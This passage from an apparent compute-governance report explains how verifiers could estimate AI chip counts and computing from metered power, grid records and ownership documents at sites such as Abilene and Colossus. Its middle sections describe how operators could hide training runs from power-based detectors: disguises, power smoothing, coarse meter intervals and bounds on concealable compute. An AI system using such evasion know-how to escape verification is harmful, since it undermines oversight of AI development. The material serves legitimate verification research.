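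The newer turbines at Southaven may also be larger than the 27 in the complaint, which average 18 MW. Cleanview found nearly 60 turbines in satellite images of xAI's two sites and put their combined capacity at 1.5 GW, or about 25 MW each. But its count is hard to reconcile with 59 turbines at Southaven alone, unless the two counts are from different dates.

### Which data centre gets the power

The sources differ on which data centres the Southaven plant supplies. The complaint links the plant to Colossus 2. Our Tupelo reports that it supplies both Memphis data centres, while Oladimeji (2026) writes that the permitted turbines will supply Colossus 2 and a third data centre, Colossus 3, on the Mississippi side. All three accounts could be correct, but for different times.

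The plant's total output doesn't show how much power each data centre uses. If the plant generated 600 MW for Colossus 2 and Colossus 3 together, its meter would read the same however they split the power. Listing the full 600 MW under each data centre would double the total, and dividing it equally would be a guess. A verifier needs separate meters on the lines to each data centre.

A turbine count also leaves out grid power and batteries, so it isn't enough to compare power supply with demand at Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware reports plans for about 860,000 Nvidia GB300 chips across four buildings. At 1.4 kW per chip and Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74, they would need about 2.1 GW of IT power. The 41 permitted turbines could supply little more than half of that, even if none were held in reserve and none of their power went to cooling. If xAI installs all the chips, it will need much more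 power from other sources.

### Vantage's site in Virginia

The balance is much simpler at the developer Vantage's data centre in Virginia. The local utility said it couldn't connect the site for many years, so Vantage brought in eight SMT-130 turbines. According to Cleanview, the turbines have supplied all of the site's power since September 2025 and run at all hours.

Grid import, exports and other users' load are therefore zero, unless Vantage shares its turbines with another user. At the 13 MW rating in the xAI complaint, the eight turbines could supply at most 104 MW of facility power. Normal use is probably lower, because a site with no grid connection needs spare capacity during repairs. With one turbine kept in reserve, the limit is 91 MW, or 65 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

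A grid operator's records would show no load here, although the data centre is working. Vantage plans to connect to the grid eventually. When it does, the utility's meter could jump from zero to tens of megawatts without anyone installing a chip, and a verifier with only the grid data might mistake the jump for a new phase.

Sites that generate some of their own power are no longer rare. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of the power that the AI company Anthropic has contracted. A verifier using only grid meters would miss that quarter, and the error would be concentrated at a few sites.

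### How much of a requested connection gets used

The best public data on requested and actual load comes from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. ERCOT tracks customers with a peak demand of at least 75 MW at one site. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, reported that data centres and cryptocurrency mines made up over 90% of the large loads that ERCOT had approved to draw power.

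Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the totals from ERCOT's April 2026 report:

| Stage of the request | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Required studies complete | 22 |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

Only 1.3% of the requested power was in use, so a requested connection is very poor evidence of a working data centre. The figure can't be used to predict how many requests will fail, because many are for later years and some may be duplicates.

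Approval to energise is better evidence, though it still overstates use. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), from 13 March, reports that customers with approval for 9,042 MW had individual peaks that month totalling 3,883 MW, or 43% of the approved amount. The most they drew at one moment was 3,801 MW. Both figures cover less than two weeks of March, so the final peaks may have been higher. The slides misprint the year as 2025.

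The 5.9 GW in the April table is larger because ERCOT uses each customer's highest reading ever for that category. By this measure, customers had reached about 65% of their approved load. The share was 82% in late 2023, according to Springer's *Integrating Large Flexible Loads*, though his figure may use peaks from a different period. Approvals have tripled since then, so many of the newer sites have probably had little time to reach their approved load.

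ERCOT discounts the requests. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports that data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested, and that new large loads of all kinds were about 220 days late on average. Some requests had only a letter from an officer of the utility, not a signed connection agreement. Of the load in these letters that was due to start in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

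ERCOT's 2025 forecast therefore moved each start date back by 180 days and applied both percentages to data centres that had only a letter. For a request of 300 MW:

300 × 0.498 × 0.554 = 83 MW

By 2026, the requests had grown until utilities' figures implied peak demand of roughly 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the grid's record. ERCOT (2026) reports that the state regulator then chose to base the adjusted forecast on projects that pass a stricter entry test, instead of discounting every request based on past results.

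The percentages are averages, so a verifier shouldn't apply them to a single site. Suppose Crusoe requested 1,200 MW at Abilene, the combined rating of its two substations. Discounting that by half would give an estimate of 600 MW. But the six buildings Oracle had delivered by September 2026 could draw up to 882 MW at Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW each, so the estimate would leave out nearly a third of their capacity.

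### How load builds up after a phase opens

Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues studied meter readings from 54 data centres on the Texas grid in *Predicting the Unpredictable*. They compared the date of the first reading above zero with the date when the load became large enough to suggest that computing had started. They judged the second date by eye.

| Type | Sites | Median delay (days) | Mean delay (days) | Delay at the 90th percentile (days) |
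|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, large cloud and internet companies | 6 | 0 | 248 | 800 |
| Other sites of the same companies | 28 | 88 | 289 | 1,042 |
| Rented to several tenants | 7 | 0 | 19 | 92 |
| Cryptocurrency mines | 13 | 42 | 141 | 305 |

At least half of the six AI sites seem to have started computing as soon as they drew power, but the slowest took about two years. A first meter reading therefore gives the earliest date a phase could have become operational, and the actual date may be much later. With so few sites, the averages could easily change.

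Load then kept rising for one to two years. At sites with at least four and a half years of data, the highest load recorded to date levelled off at 40–50% of the authorised connection. A typical day's peak was about 20% for the first 1,000 days and 30% by the end of the study.

Those sites opened by early 2021, before the current generation of large AI data centres, and some were cryptocurrency mines. New AI sites may well use more of their grid connection capacity. Their power use may also rise slowly, because the largest are built in several phases. Utility Dive reports that 17 large loads near the end of ERCOT's approval process, mostly data centres, are expected to reach a combined peak of 6.6 GW over about five years.

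### The meters to ask for

To apply the power balance to each building, a verifier needs readings from:

- every grid connection, with imports and exports recorded separately
- every generator, including rented and trailer-mounted units
- the batteries, with charging and discharging recorded separately
- the supply line into each building, and each tenant's supply within a shared building
- the IT equipment in each building, measured after the backup power units

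The last of these gives IT power directly, so the verifier doesn't have to assume a PUE. All the meters should record at the same intervals, such as every 15 minutes, and the records should begin before the phase opened so that the verifier can see the load build up.

A single meter at the campus gate can't replace them. In the worked example, if the other tenant moved out and the operator filled the space with 60 MW of its own equipment, the gate meter would still read 180 MW, even though the operator's facility power would have risen from 230 to 290 MW. Power from a private plant like the one at Southaven might not pass through the utility's meter.

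The full set of readings also lets a verifier check for missing equipment. In the example, the grid and the turbines supply 300 MW, which goes to the batteries, the tenant and the operator's buildings. If the meters on the operator's buildings added up to 200 MW instead of 230 MW, 30 MW would be unaccounted for. Electrical losses could explain a few megawatts. A faulty meter or an undeclared building could explain the rest.

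Utility forms already collect some of this information. One from ERCOT (2025) covers the expected load by month or year, how much load is moving from another substation, and how much of its load the customer will serve with its own generators. Load moved from another substation matters because switching a building to a new supply raises the reading on the new meter and lowers it on the old one, without changing the number of chips.

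Public grid data usually doesn't include readings for a single site. ERCOT, for example, merges customers with others when fewer than five fall into a category, to protect their data. So a verifier may need to ask the utility, the power plant's owner and each tenant separately for readings.

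## What metered power says about chips and computing

A single power reading can't establish both how many chips a building holds and how heavily they are loaded. Suppose the meters on a building's IT equipment read 63 MW. A B200 needs about 2.1 kW at full load, including its share of the servers and network, so the building could be running about 30,000 B200s at full load or about 50,000 at an average of 60% of full load.

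| What could be drawing 63 MW | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| B200s at full load | 30,000 | 76,000 |
| B200s averaging 80% | 38,000 | 95,000 |
| B200s averaging 60% | 50,000 | 127,000 |
| B200s, 27,000 at full load and 23,000 idle | 50,000 | 127,000 |
| H100s at full load | 43,000 | 43,000 |

The idle chips in the fourth row matter because idle servers still use power. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured H100 servers at an American national laboratory. At idle, a server's four H100s and two ordinary processors drew about 12% of what they drew in stress tests. The table assumes the same share for B200 servers. The last row uses Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.82 for H100 servers and the usual 1.14 for other IT equipment.

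If the meters cover only AI equipment, the reading sets a minimum number of chips, since it would take at least 30,000 B200s to use 63 MW. It does not set a maximum, because chips that are switched off draw no power.

### Narrowing down the number of chips

The simplest improvement is to use the peak reading instead of the average. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs the power use of a fleet of 155,410 GPUs over 185 days. The average was 56 MW, or 82% of the peak. Much of that gap came from growth. The fleet used 39% more power in the last week than in the first, while the daily swing averaged only 6%. A verifier should therefore compare a peak reading with the equipment installed at that time.

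The same fleet is an extreme example of how assuming the wrong chip type can distort an estimate. It used about 360 W per GPU, even with cooling included. Someone who assumed the chips were B200s would have estimated fewer than 27,000, about a sixth of the real number.

Chips doing ordinary work often stay below their rated power, even at their peak. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a server rated at 10.2 kW peaked at 8.4 kW while training models. With those figures, dividing a site's peak power by the rated power would undercount its chips by about 18%. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses similar figures in its model, with a maximum of 8.5 kW per server and an average of 7.3 kW.

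A supervised full-load test removes most of this uncertainty. The operator runs the same demanding program on every chip while an inspector reads the meters, then stops it and lets the chips idle:

chips = (site power at full load − site power at idle) ÷ (power per chip at full load − power per chip at idle)

In the 50,000-chip building, IT power would rise from about 12.5 MW to 104.4 MW. Dividing the 91.9 MW increase by 1.84 kW per chip gives 50,000 chips. The subtraction cancels any load that stays constant, such as storage. The inspector can get the two per-chip power figures by metering one rack with a known number of chips during the test.

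The program has to be a stress test. Vercellino and colleagues used a standard benchmark to bring H100s to 696 W, close to their 700 W rating. But when they trained an image generator on 16 servers, the total power swung between about 12 and 48 kW, so two readings taken at different moments could differ by a factor of four. Racks that are switched off during the test don't add to the reading, so the result is still a minimum.

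Rated power can also mislead, because operators can set a lower limit in software. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a working Meta site with about 83,000 B200-generation chips and a 150 MW supply. Meta planned for 960 W per chip instead of the rated 1,200 W, because more chips at lower power would do more work in total. It calculated that the same supply could run 74,000 chips at 1,200 W or 86,000 at 960 W. The number of ports on its network switches limited the actual total to about 83,000.

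Epoch AI's factors would give about 72,000 chips for that site, 13% below the true number. The factors agree well with Meta's own figure for chips at full rated power, so most of the error comes from the power limit. Meta raised that limit to 1,020 W after testing the installed chips. A verifier therefore needs to know both the chip type and the power limit on the day of the reading.

Meters closer to the racks make small discrepancies easier to detect. At the Meta site, the lowest level of power panel can supply up to 197.5 kW, enough for about four racks of 36 chips. A missing rack would reduce a full panel's load by about a quarter, but a 63 MW reading by less than 0.1%. Panel readings also help to distinguish racks of AI chips from racks of storage or network switches, which a site total combines.

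Readings from the racks' own power supplies are less reliable. Ardestani and colleagues found that these were consistently higher than the power the racks were using, probably because the supplies' makers wanted to avoid overloads. The researchers corrected the readings by comparing them with those from the panel sensors. A verifier with only the rack readings would need to make a similar correction to avoid overestimating the load.

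### How much computing the energy paid for

The number of chips alone does not determine how much computing they did. A simple method estimates computing speed from power. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) assumes that a cluster's power rises linearly from idle to peak as its computing speed rises. On that assumption, 50,000 B200s drawing 63 MW would be working at about 55% of their top speed.

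Assuming a fixed relationship between power and computing may be good enough for planning a grid, but the relationship can change. In Meta's simulations, lowering a chip's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W cut its power by 17% and its performance by only 5%. A verifier also has to consider that an operator might be trying to hide some of its computing.

Kimpson and colleagues examined that harder case in their paper on covert computing. Their model starts from:

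energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

Overhead includes cooling and the power a chip uses at idle. Computation is hard to estimate from metered power because energy per operation varies a great deal. In the paper's measurements, an Nvidia A100 used from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a 25-fold difference.

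Number format caused most of the variation in energy use, with a factor of 13.5 between the formats that used the least and the most. The data being processed changed energy use by a factor of nearly two, because a chip uses less energy when fewer of its transistors have to switch. Clock speed, the rate at which the chip steps through its work, probably adds a factor of about 1.5, since faster clocks need higher voltages. This is an estimate from physics, because the researchers couldn't control the clock on their machine.

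They then defined a measure called beta (β):

β = largest undeclared computation that the power record can't exclude ÷ most computation the machine could do in the declared number format over the same period

A β of 0.1 means the record could be consistent with undeclared work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity. β can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

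Two assumptions apply throughout: the verifier can trust the meter, and the declared work really ran, so the declaration is a truthful minimum. A power meter can't confirm the second. If an operator declared work that never ran, the energy set aside for it could have powered something else, and β would not account for that.

β depends on two limits. There must be enough unexplained energy for the undeclared work, and enough free time on the chip. For declared work in 16-bit numbers, the A100 measurements give:

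energy limit = 2.14 × h + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the declared work as a share of what the chip could do. As h rises, there is more uncertainty about energy but less free time, and β is the smaller of the limits set by these two effects. The 2.14 comes from uncertainty about the energy used per declared operation, which was between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead, and the 2 allows for undeclared work done in 8-bit numbers, which runs twice as fast.

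The limits meet when h is 0.42 and β is 1.16. At that point, a chip whose operator declares work equal to 42% of its capacity could have done up to 158%, almost four times as much. This is the worst case, and it assumes that the verifier has checked the number format of the declared work. The uncertainty would be greater with a power reading alone.

The calculated worst case may not be achievable, because it assumes the most favourable value for the operator in every part of the formula at once. The researchers also ran pairs of schedules that used the same total energy, with undeclared work in only one of each pair. The most they concealed was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case on this hardware is between 0.41 and 1.16.

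More information brings the upper limit down. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| Added condition | β at most |
|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work at the same clock speed to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
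| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead can't be that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the work reduces β the most, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed; otherwise β stays at about 1. The researchers say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use, so the rows below the first describe what a verifier might achieve later. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. With a different make of chip, it could be about 0.54.

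Even a β of 0.059 could matter at a large site. One Abilene building has a theoretical speed of about 1.3 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. If the A100 result applied to the whole building, undeclared work could reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in about sixteen days. But nobody has shown that it does, and the paper gives no β for many chips sharing power and cooling. Its measurements cover one GPU model and come from the chip's own energy counter. An external meter would add its own errors and include power conversion and cooling loads, which would make β larger.

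### Recognising training from its power use

Knowing what kind of work the chips were doing would help with some rules, even without a total. Three studies from autumn 2026 tried to identify the type of work from electrical measurements. Two measured a single chip and one simulated a whole site.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering the training and use of 17 language models and 25 other activities, including idling. They built a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.955 out of 1 across the three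 categories.

Training was recognisable mainly by the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. This update is limited by memory speed and draws less power than the rest of the step.

The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested a classifier on each method after training it on examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the methods and 48–88% for the fourth, which rose to at least 98% with an extra rule. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

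An accuracy of 97% is impressive for a five-second recording but too low for continuous monitoring. Monitoring one chip produces 720 recordings an hour. If the classifier had the same error rate in use, it would misclassify about 22 of them, so a verifier would need to combine many recordings before drawing a conclusion.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach, also on one H200. His detector learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. The declared work was idling and answering requests (reading prompts and generating text). In 23.4 hours of recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When it ran continuously for a day of tests, it found all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

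One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 50,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The real rate could easily be different, because the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. The study also used a single small model, whereas a commercial site would run many models with varying demand.

This approach depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector was in alarm for almost all of the idle time, which an inspector would notice. Other faults in the recording made the detector miss all 188 episodes without raising an alarm. An inspector would therefore need to supervise the recording and then test the detector by running known training. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during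 ordinary, undeclared non-AI work.

Putting a probe on every chip may not be practical, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether one meter for a whole site could be enough. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, often about once a second. The site's power rises and falls in the same rhythm, and the researchers' detector follows that rhythm as it speeds up or slows down.

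In simulated five-minute records, the detector found at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of records. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Readings every 15 minutes, which are adequate for working out how a campus divides its power, would therefore be useless for detecting training runs.

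The detector still caught at least 87% of runs within a day when they used the most effective disguise in the study, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, training with that disguise took 93% more computing to get the same result.

The detector can mistake large batches of inference or a chip's own power controls for training, because both can produce a similar regular cycle. It can also miss training runs with longer cycles, because it only searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds for the cycles of large training runs on H100s.

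The main weakness is that all the site data was synthetic. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but had to devise their own model of inference and had no site records to check it against.

Evidence from a real site is less encouraging. Operators have good reasons to smooth out large power swings, which can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. Ardestani and colleagues report that smoothing completely removed the training pulses from the power record of a large cluster at Meta. The detector would probably have found nothing there, even though Meta was smoothing its power for engineering reasons and apparently not to hide anything.

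### With and without a chip inventory

Meter readings alone are most useful when they contradict an operator's declaration. If an operator declares 30,000 B200s and the IT meters reach 80 MW, the declared chips account for at most 63 MW. The other 17 MW could be powering about 8,000 undeclared chips, or other equipment that the operator should be able to show an inspector.

A low reading is much harder to interpret. If the operator declares 50,000 B200s and the meters never go above 63 MW, as many as 20,000 of the chips could be missing, or all 50,000 could be present but lightly used. Only a count of the chips, with their types and power limits, can distinguish between these two cases.

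A chip count sets an upper limit on computing, and meter readings can sometimes lower that limit. At their peak 8-bit speed, 50,000 B200s could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in thirty days. If the meters showed no IT power for ten of those days, the limit would fall to 4.3 × 10²⁶.

Low power doesn't justify a similar reduction. On the A100, β was as high as 0.26 even with no declared work, because idle power varied so much. If the building drew 60% of its maximum power, the verifier still can't reduce the limit to 60% of its value, because the energy per operation might have been lower than usual.

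This makes it hard to show that a large building stayed under a training threshold. The 50,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than five days at full speed. Unless the power was off for most of the month, the verifier would need records of the computing jobs to rule out a training run of that size.

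## Assigning chips among owners, lenders and users

Chip counts and meter readings describe a building, but most of the rules put duties on companies. A verifier who finds 50,000 chips in one Abilene building still has to work out which company must report them. At least six companies could plausibly mention those same chips in a press release.

### The roles at Abilene

| Role | At Abilene | What it probably knows about the chips | Existing rules that reach this role |
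|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium, on whose campus the buildings stand | Planned power and number of buildings | Texas Senate Bill 6, if it requests the grid connection |
| Building owner | A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Design capacity and floor area | EU energy reporting, for sites in Europe |
| Equity investor | Blue Owl's funds and Primary | Design capacity, rent and completion dates | None |
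| Lender | JPMorgan and other banks | The budget and the lease, but an equipment list only if chips secure the loan | None |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Type, number, location and serial numbers | The 2023 US order, until its revocation |
| Facility operator | Crusoe | Power per hall and when racks arrived | EU energy reporting, for sites in Europe |
| Cloud customer | OpenAI | The capacity it rents and the jobs it runs | None, unless it is also the developer |
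| Model developer | OpenAI | Total operations used to train each model | EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

In October 2024, Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two buildings with two investors, Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital. According to TipRanks' *Blue Owl Capital announces $3.4B joint venture to fund data center capacity*, the two investors sponsor the buildings while Crusoe designs, builds and operates them. The buildings are on the Lancium Clean Campus, but a verifier would need the deeds to confirm who owns the land under each one.

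JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan in January 2025. A press release from the investors' lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), described the tenant only as a large "hyperscale" company, meaning one that runs very large data centres. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* identified the tenant as Oracle, citing a Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. The press release also called Stargate a federal government initiative, when it was a joint venture of Oracle, SoftBank and OpenAI, so it may be reliable about the loan but not about other details.

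A group of banks led by JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion for the other six buildings, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). Husch Blackwell, Crusoe's law firm, put the joint venture at $15 billion by then.

Dividing the venture's funding by the cost of a chip does not show how many chips the site has. The two venture figures and the two loans total $27.8 billion. Epoch AI's cost model allows $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power for servers and networks, or about $55,000 per B200, so the total would pay for about 510,000 chips, a plausible number for a site designed for 400,000. However, the $15 billion probably includes the original $3.4 billion, the loans help to pay for the venture's buildings, and the money may not have bought any chips, because Oracle buys those separately. Epoch AI notes that Oracle spends the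 "vast majority" of its capital budget on computing equipment, because it leases its data centres.

A law requiring "the operator" to report a chip count would be ambiguous at Abilene, since Crusoe runs the buildings and Oracle runs the computers. Oracle is the better choice because it should have the inventory. Crusoe would be a useful second source, as it supplies the power and can see racks arrive. A lender could be another, but only if the chips are its collateral, which would give it a financial reason to check that they exist.

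### Hyperion and Colossus

At its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, Meta combines roles that different companies have at Abilene. It will use the computing itself, and Epoch AI expects it to share ownership of the data centre with outside investors. Its joint-venture partner is Blue Owl, which is also involved at Abilene.

A verifier would need the venture agreement to learn whether the venture owns the chips or only the buildings. If it owns only the buildings, Meta's own inventory should cover the whole site. If the venture owned 100,000 chips and outside investors held 80% of it, a rule that divided chips by ownership share would assign only 20,000 to Meta, although Meta would be using all of them. Epoch AI wants to know who controls the computing, so it assigns all of such a site to the technology company. It doesn't apply strict legal criteria, so its figures can't show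 who has legal title.

Legal title is even harder to trace at xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis, which now belong to SpaceX. Epoch AI says outside investors own part of some xAI data centres. Such investors often use a special-purpose vehicle, a new company that borrows money, buys chips and rents them to their user. SpaceX leases computing equipment in this way from Valor, an investment firm whose head, Antonio Gracias, is also a SpaceX director.

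Published figures for these arrangements vary widely:

| Figure | Source | B200s it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| About $20.2 billion in payments to Valor | Space War | 370,000 |
| About $9 billion owed on AI infrastructure | A forum comment quoting the prospectus, in *SpaceX S-1* | 165,000 |
| $4.5 billion Valor lease | The Information, summarised in Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus* (2026) | 82,000 |

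The last column again uses $55,000 per chip. The amounts may overlap, and lease payments include interest and profit for Valor, so none of them gives a usable chip count.

The prospectus attributes the $9 billion to "failed sale-leaseback transactions". In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back. The transaction fails if it doesn't meet the accounting definition of a sale, in which case the company keeps the equipment in its accounts and records the investor's money as debt. The investor could therefore hold a contract of sale for chips that SpaceX still lists as assets. A verifier who added the two companies' lists would count those chips twice, even if both companies reported honestly.

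SpaceX also rents computing to other AI developers. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on its May 2026 agreements with Anthropic, which cover capacity at both Colossus sites. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips of several types, as well as newer chips at Colossus 2. At the time, SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

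The following month, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Saleem reports in *SpaceX Locks Google Into a $920 Million Per Month Compute Deal* that SpaceX told the US securities regulator the deal would provide capacity equivalent to 110,000 Nvidia chips. He describes the deal as a way to rent out Colossus 1, but Bavto (2026) writes that Anthropic has exclusive access to the whole site. If both contracts applied to Colossus 1, SpaceX would have rented out 330,000 chips at a site with about 220,000. Google's share is presumably elsewhere, and only the contract or the job records would show where.

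Rent doesn't give a reliable chip count either. Google pays about $8,400 a month per chip. At that price, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 149,000 chips, but Colossus 1 alone has more than 220,000. The difference may come from Colossus 1's older chips, or from better terms for a larger customer.

### One record for each batch of chips

Suppose a builder announces a data centre for 100,000 chips. The cloud company that will own the chips, the AI developer that will rent them and an investor in the building each announce the same chips. All four announcements are true, but adding them up gives 400,000 chips.

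Duplicates are harder to spot when companies don't all use the same round number. The builder may give megawatts, the investor dollars, and the developer total gigawatts for all its sites. The chain of tenants may also be longer. For example, the cloud company Nscale has committed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Microsoft, and Microsoft rents to its own customers some of the computing it gets from smaller cloud companies.

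Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by listing Nvidia chips under their owner or operator without counting them again under the tenant. It also separates deployed chips from those that companies are installing or have only announced. On 1 July 2026 it listed 100,128 deployed chips from the Grace-Blackwell family, which includes those at Abilene, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million announced.

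However, Oracle had by then reported delivering 42% of Abilene's capacity, or about 168,000 chips, more than the index's deployed total for all sites. The index apparently gave the whole Abilene project a single status, with a target of 450,000 chips. If it had listed each building separately, the chips in finished buildings would have counted as deployed.

A verifier can therefore keep one record per batch, meaning chips of one type that arrived in one building at about the same time. Each role gets its own field, with the date when that company took it on:

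| Field | Abilene, Building 1 | Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 B200s, from the design | More than 220,000, to be split by type |
| Landowner | Lancium, unless the deeds differ | To be established |
| Building owner | The joint venture, since October 2024 | SpaceX, possibly with investors |
| Lender | JPMorgan and other banks, since January 2025 | To be established |
| Chip owner | Oracle | SpaceX, or Valor for any chips it leases to SpaceX |
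| Facility operator | Crusoe | SpaceX |
| Cloud customer | OpenAI | Anthropic, since May 2026 |
| Model developer | OpenAI | xAI at first, then Anthropic |
| State | Operational since September 2025 | Operational |

The verifier totals only the chips field, so a company name can appear in any number of role fields without changing the total. If part of a batch changes hands, the verifier splits the record and gives each part its own dates. The old entries have to stay because, for example, a verifier working out Anthropic's computing for 2026 should leave out Colossus 1 for January to April, when xAI still had the site.

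An acquisition can also change the record, even if the chips stay where they are. ZURB's *SpaceX now rents AI compute to Anthropic and Google* includes Cursor, a coding tool, among SpaceX's computing customers. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. The purchase turns an outside customer into part of the company that owns the data centre, which would matter under any rule that groups companies by their ultimate parent, as the BIS rule does.

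### Contracts and accounts as evidence

| Document | What it usually measures | Public? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction loan | Dollars | Often announced, seldom published | Pays for buildings |
| Loan secured on chips | Dollars, with an equipment list that may include serial numbers | Seldom in full | Shows what the borrower pledged, not what is running |
| Chip purchase contract | Dollars and number of chips | No | The buyer can cancel or delay |
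| Delivery invoice | Number of chips, often with serial numbers | No | The address may be a server factory |
| Building lease | Megawatts and floor area | Seldom | Covers space that may be empty |
| Chip lease or cloud contract | Dollars, sometimes chips | Sometimes in part | May cover several sites |
| Tax abatement agreement | Promised investment, owner and site | Usually | Records a plan |
| Securities filing | Dollars, sometimes gigawatts | Yes | May combine sites or conceal customers |
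| Chip maker's accounts | Dollars per quarter | Yes | No site and few customer names |

Serial numbers are the most useful evidence here, because a verifier can compare them across invoices, lenders' collateral lists and racks to tell when two records describe the same chips. But the documents most likely to contain serial numbers are private. American lenders normally file a public notice when they take equipment as collateral, though the notice can describe the collateral as broadly as "all assets".

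Tax abatement agreements, in which a local government lowers a company's taxes in return for investment, are easier to get and help to identify the owner and the planned buildings. Epoch AI used one to research Goodnight, another Crusoe site.

Securities filings are public and carry legal penalties for false statements, but they are written for investors, who mostly care about money. SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but gave no chip count for a verifier to compare with that figure. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that the company's filing identified one buyer of computing only by a letter. Disclosures as specific as Google's 110,000 chips are rare.

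Contract totals in the press can be far larger than what the customer has to pay. Over their full terms, Anthropic's contract is worth about $45 billion and Google's about $30 billion. But SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from cloud agreements it signed that quarter, less than a fifth of the two contracts' combined value. The 90-day exit may explain much of the gap, since SpaceX can't rely on payments that a customer can cancel.

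Orders are also an unreliable measure of how many chips a company has. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, during the year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that it bought 224,000, and Meta never confirmed a total. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each ordered at least $10 billion of the next generation, but Epoch AI notes that customers cancelled or delayed some of those orders when the racks overheated. OpenAI had 26 gigawatts under contract in mid-2026, almost fourteen times the 1.9 gigawatts it had reported using at the end of 2025.

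Treaty proposals make little use of these documents. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations but only two include financial intelligence. A register depends on owners to report honestly, and payment records are one of the few ways to find a purchase that an owner did not report.

### What chip sales can confirm

Sales data provides a check on the declared total. If companies in one country declare a million chips but chip makers have sold them two million, someone has to account for the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten based their July 2026 estimate of hidden chips on Epoch AI's version of this data. In it, 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips had a known owner. Of the rest, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million had smaller or unknown owners.

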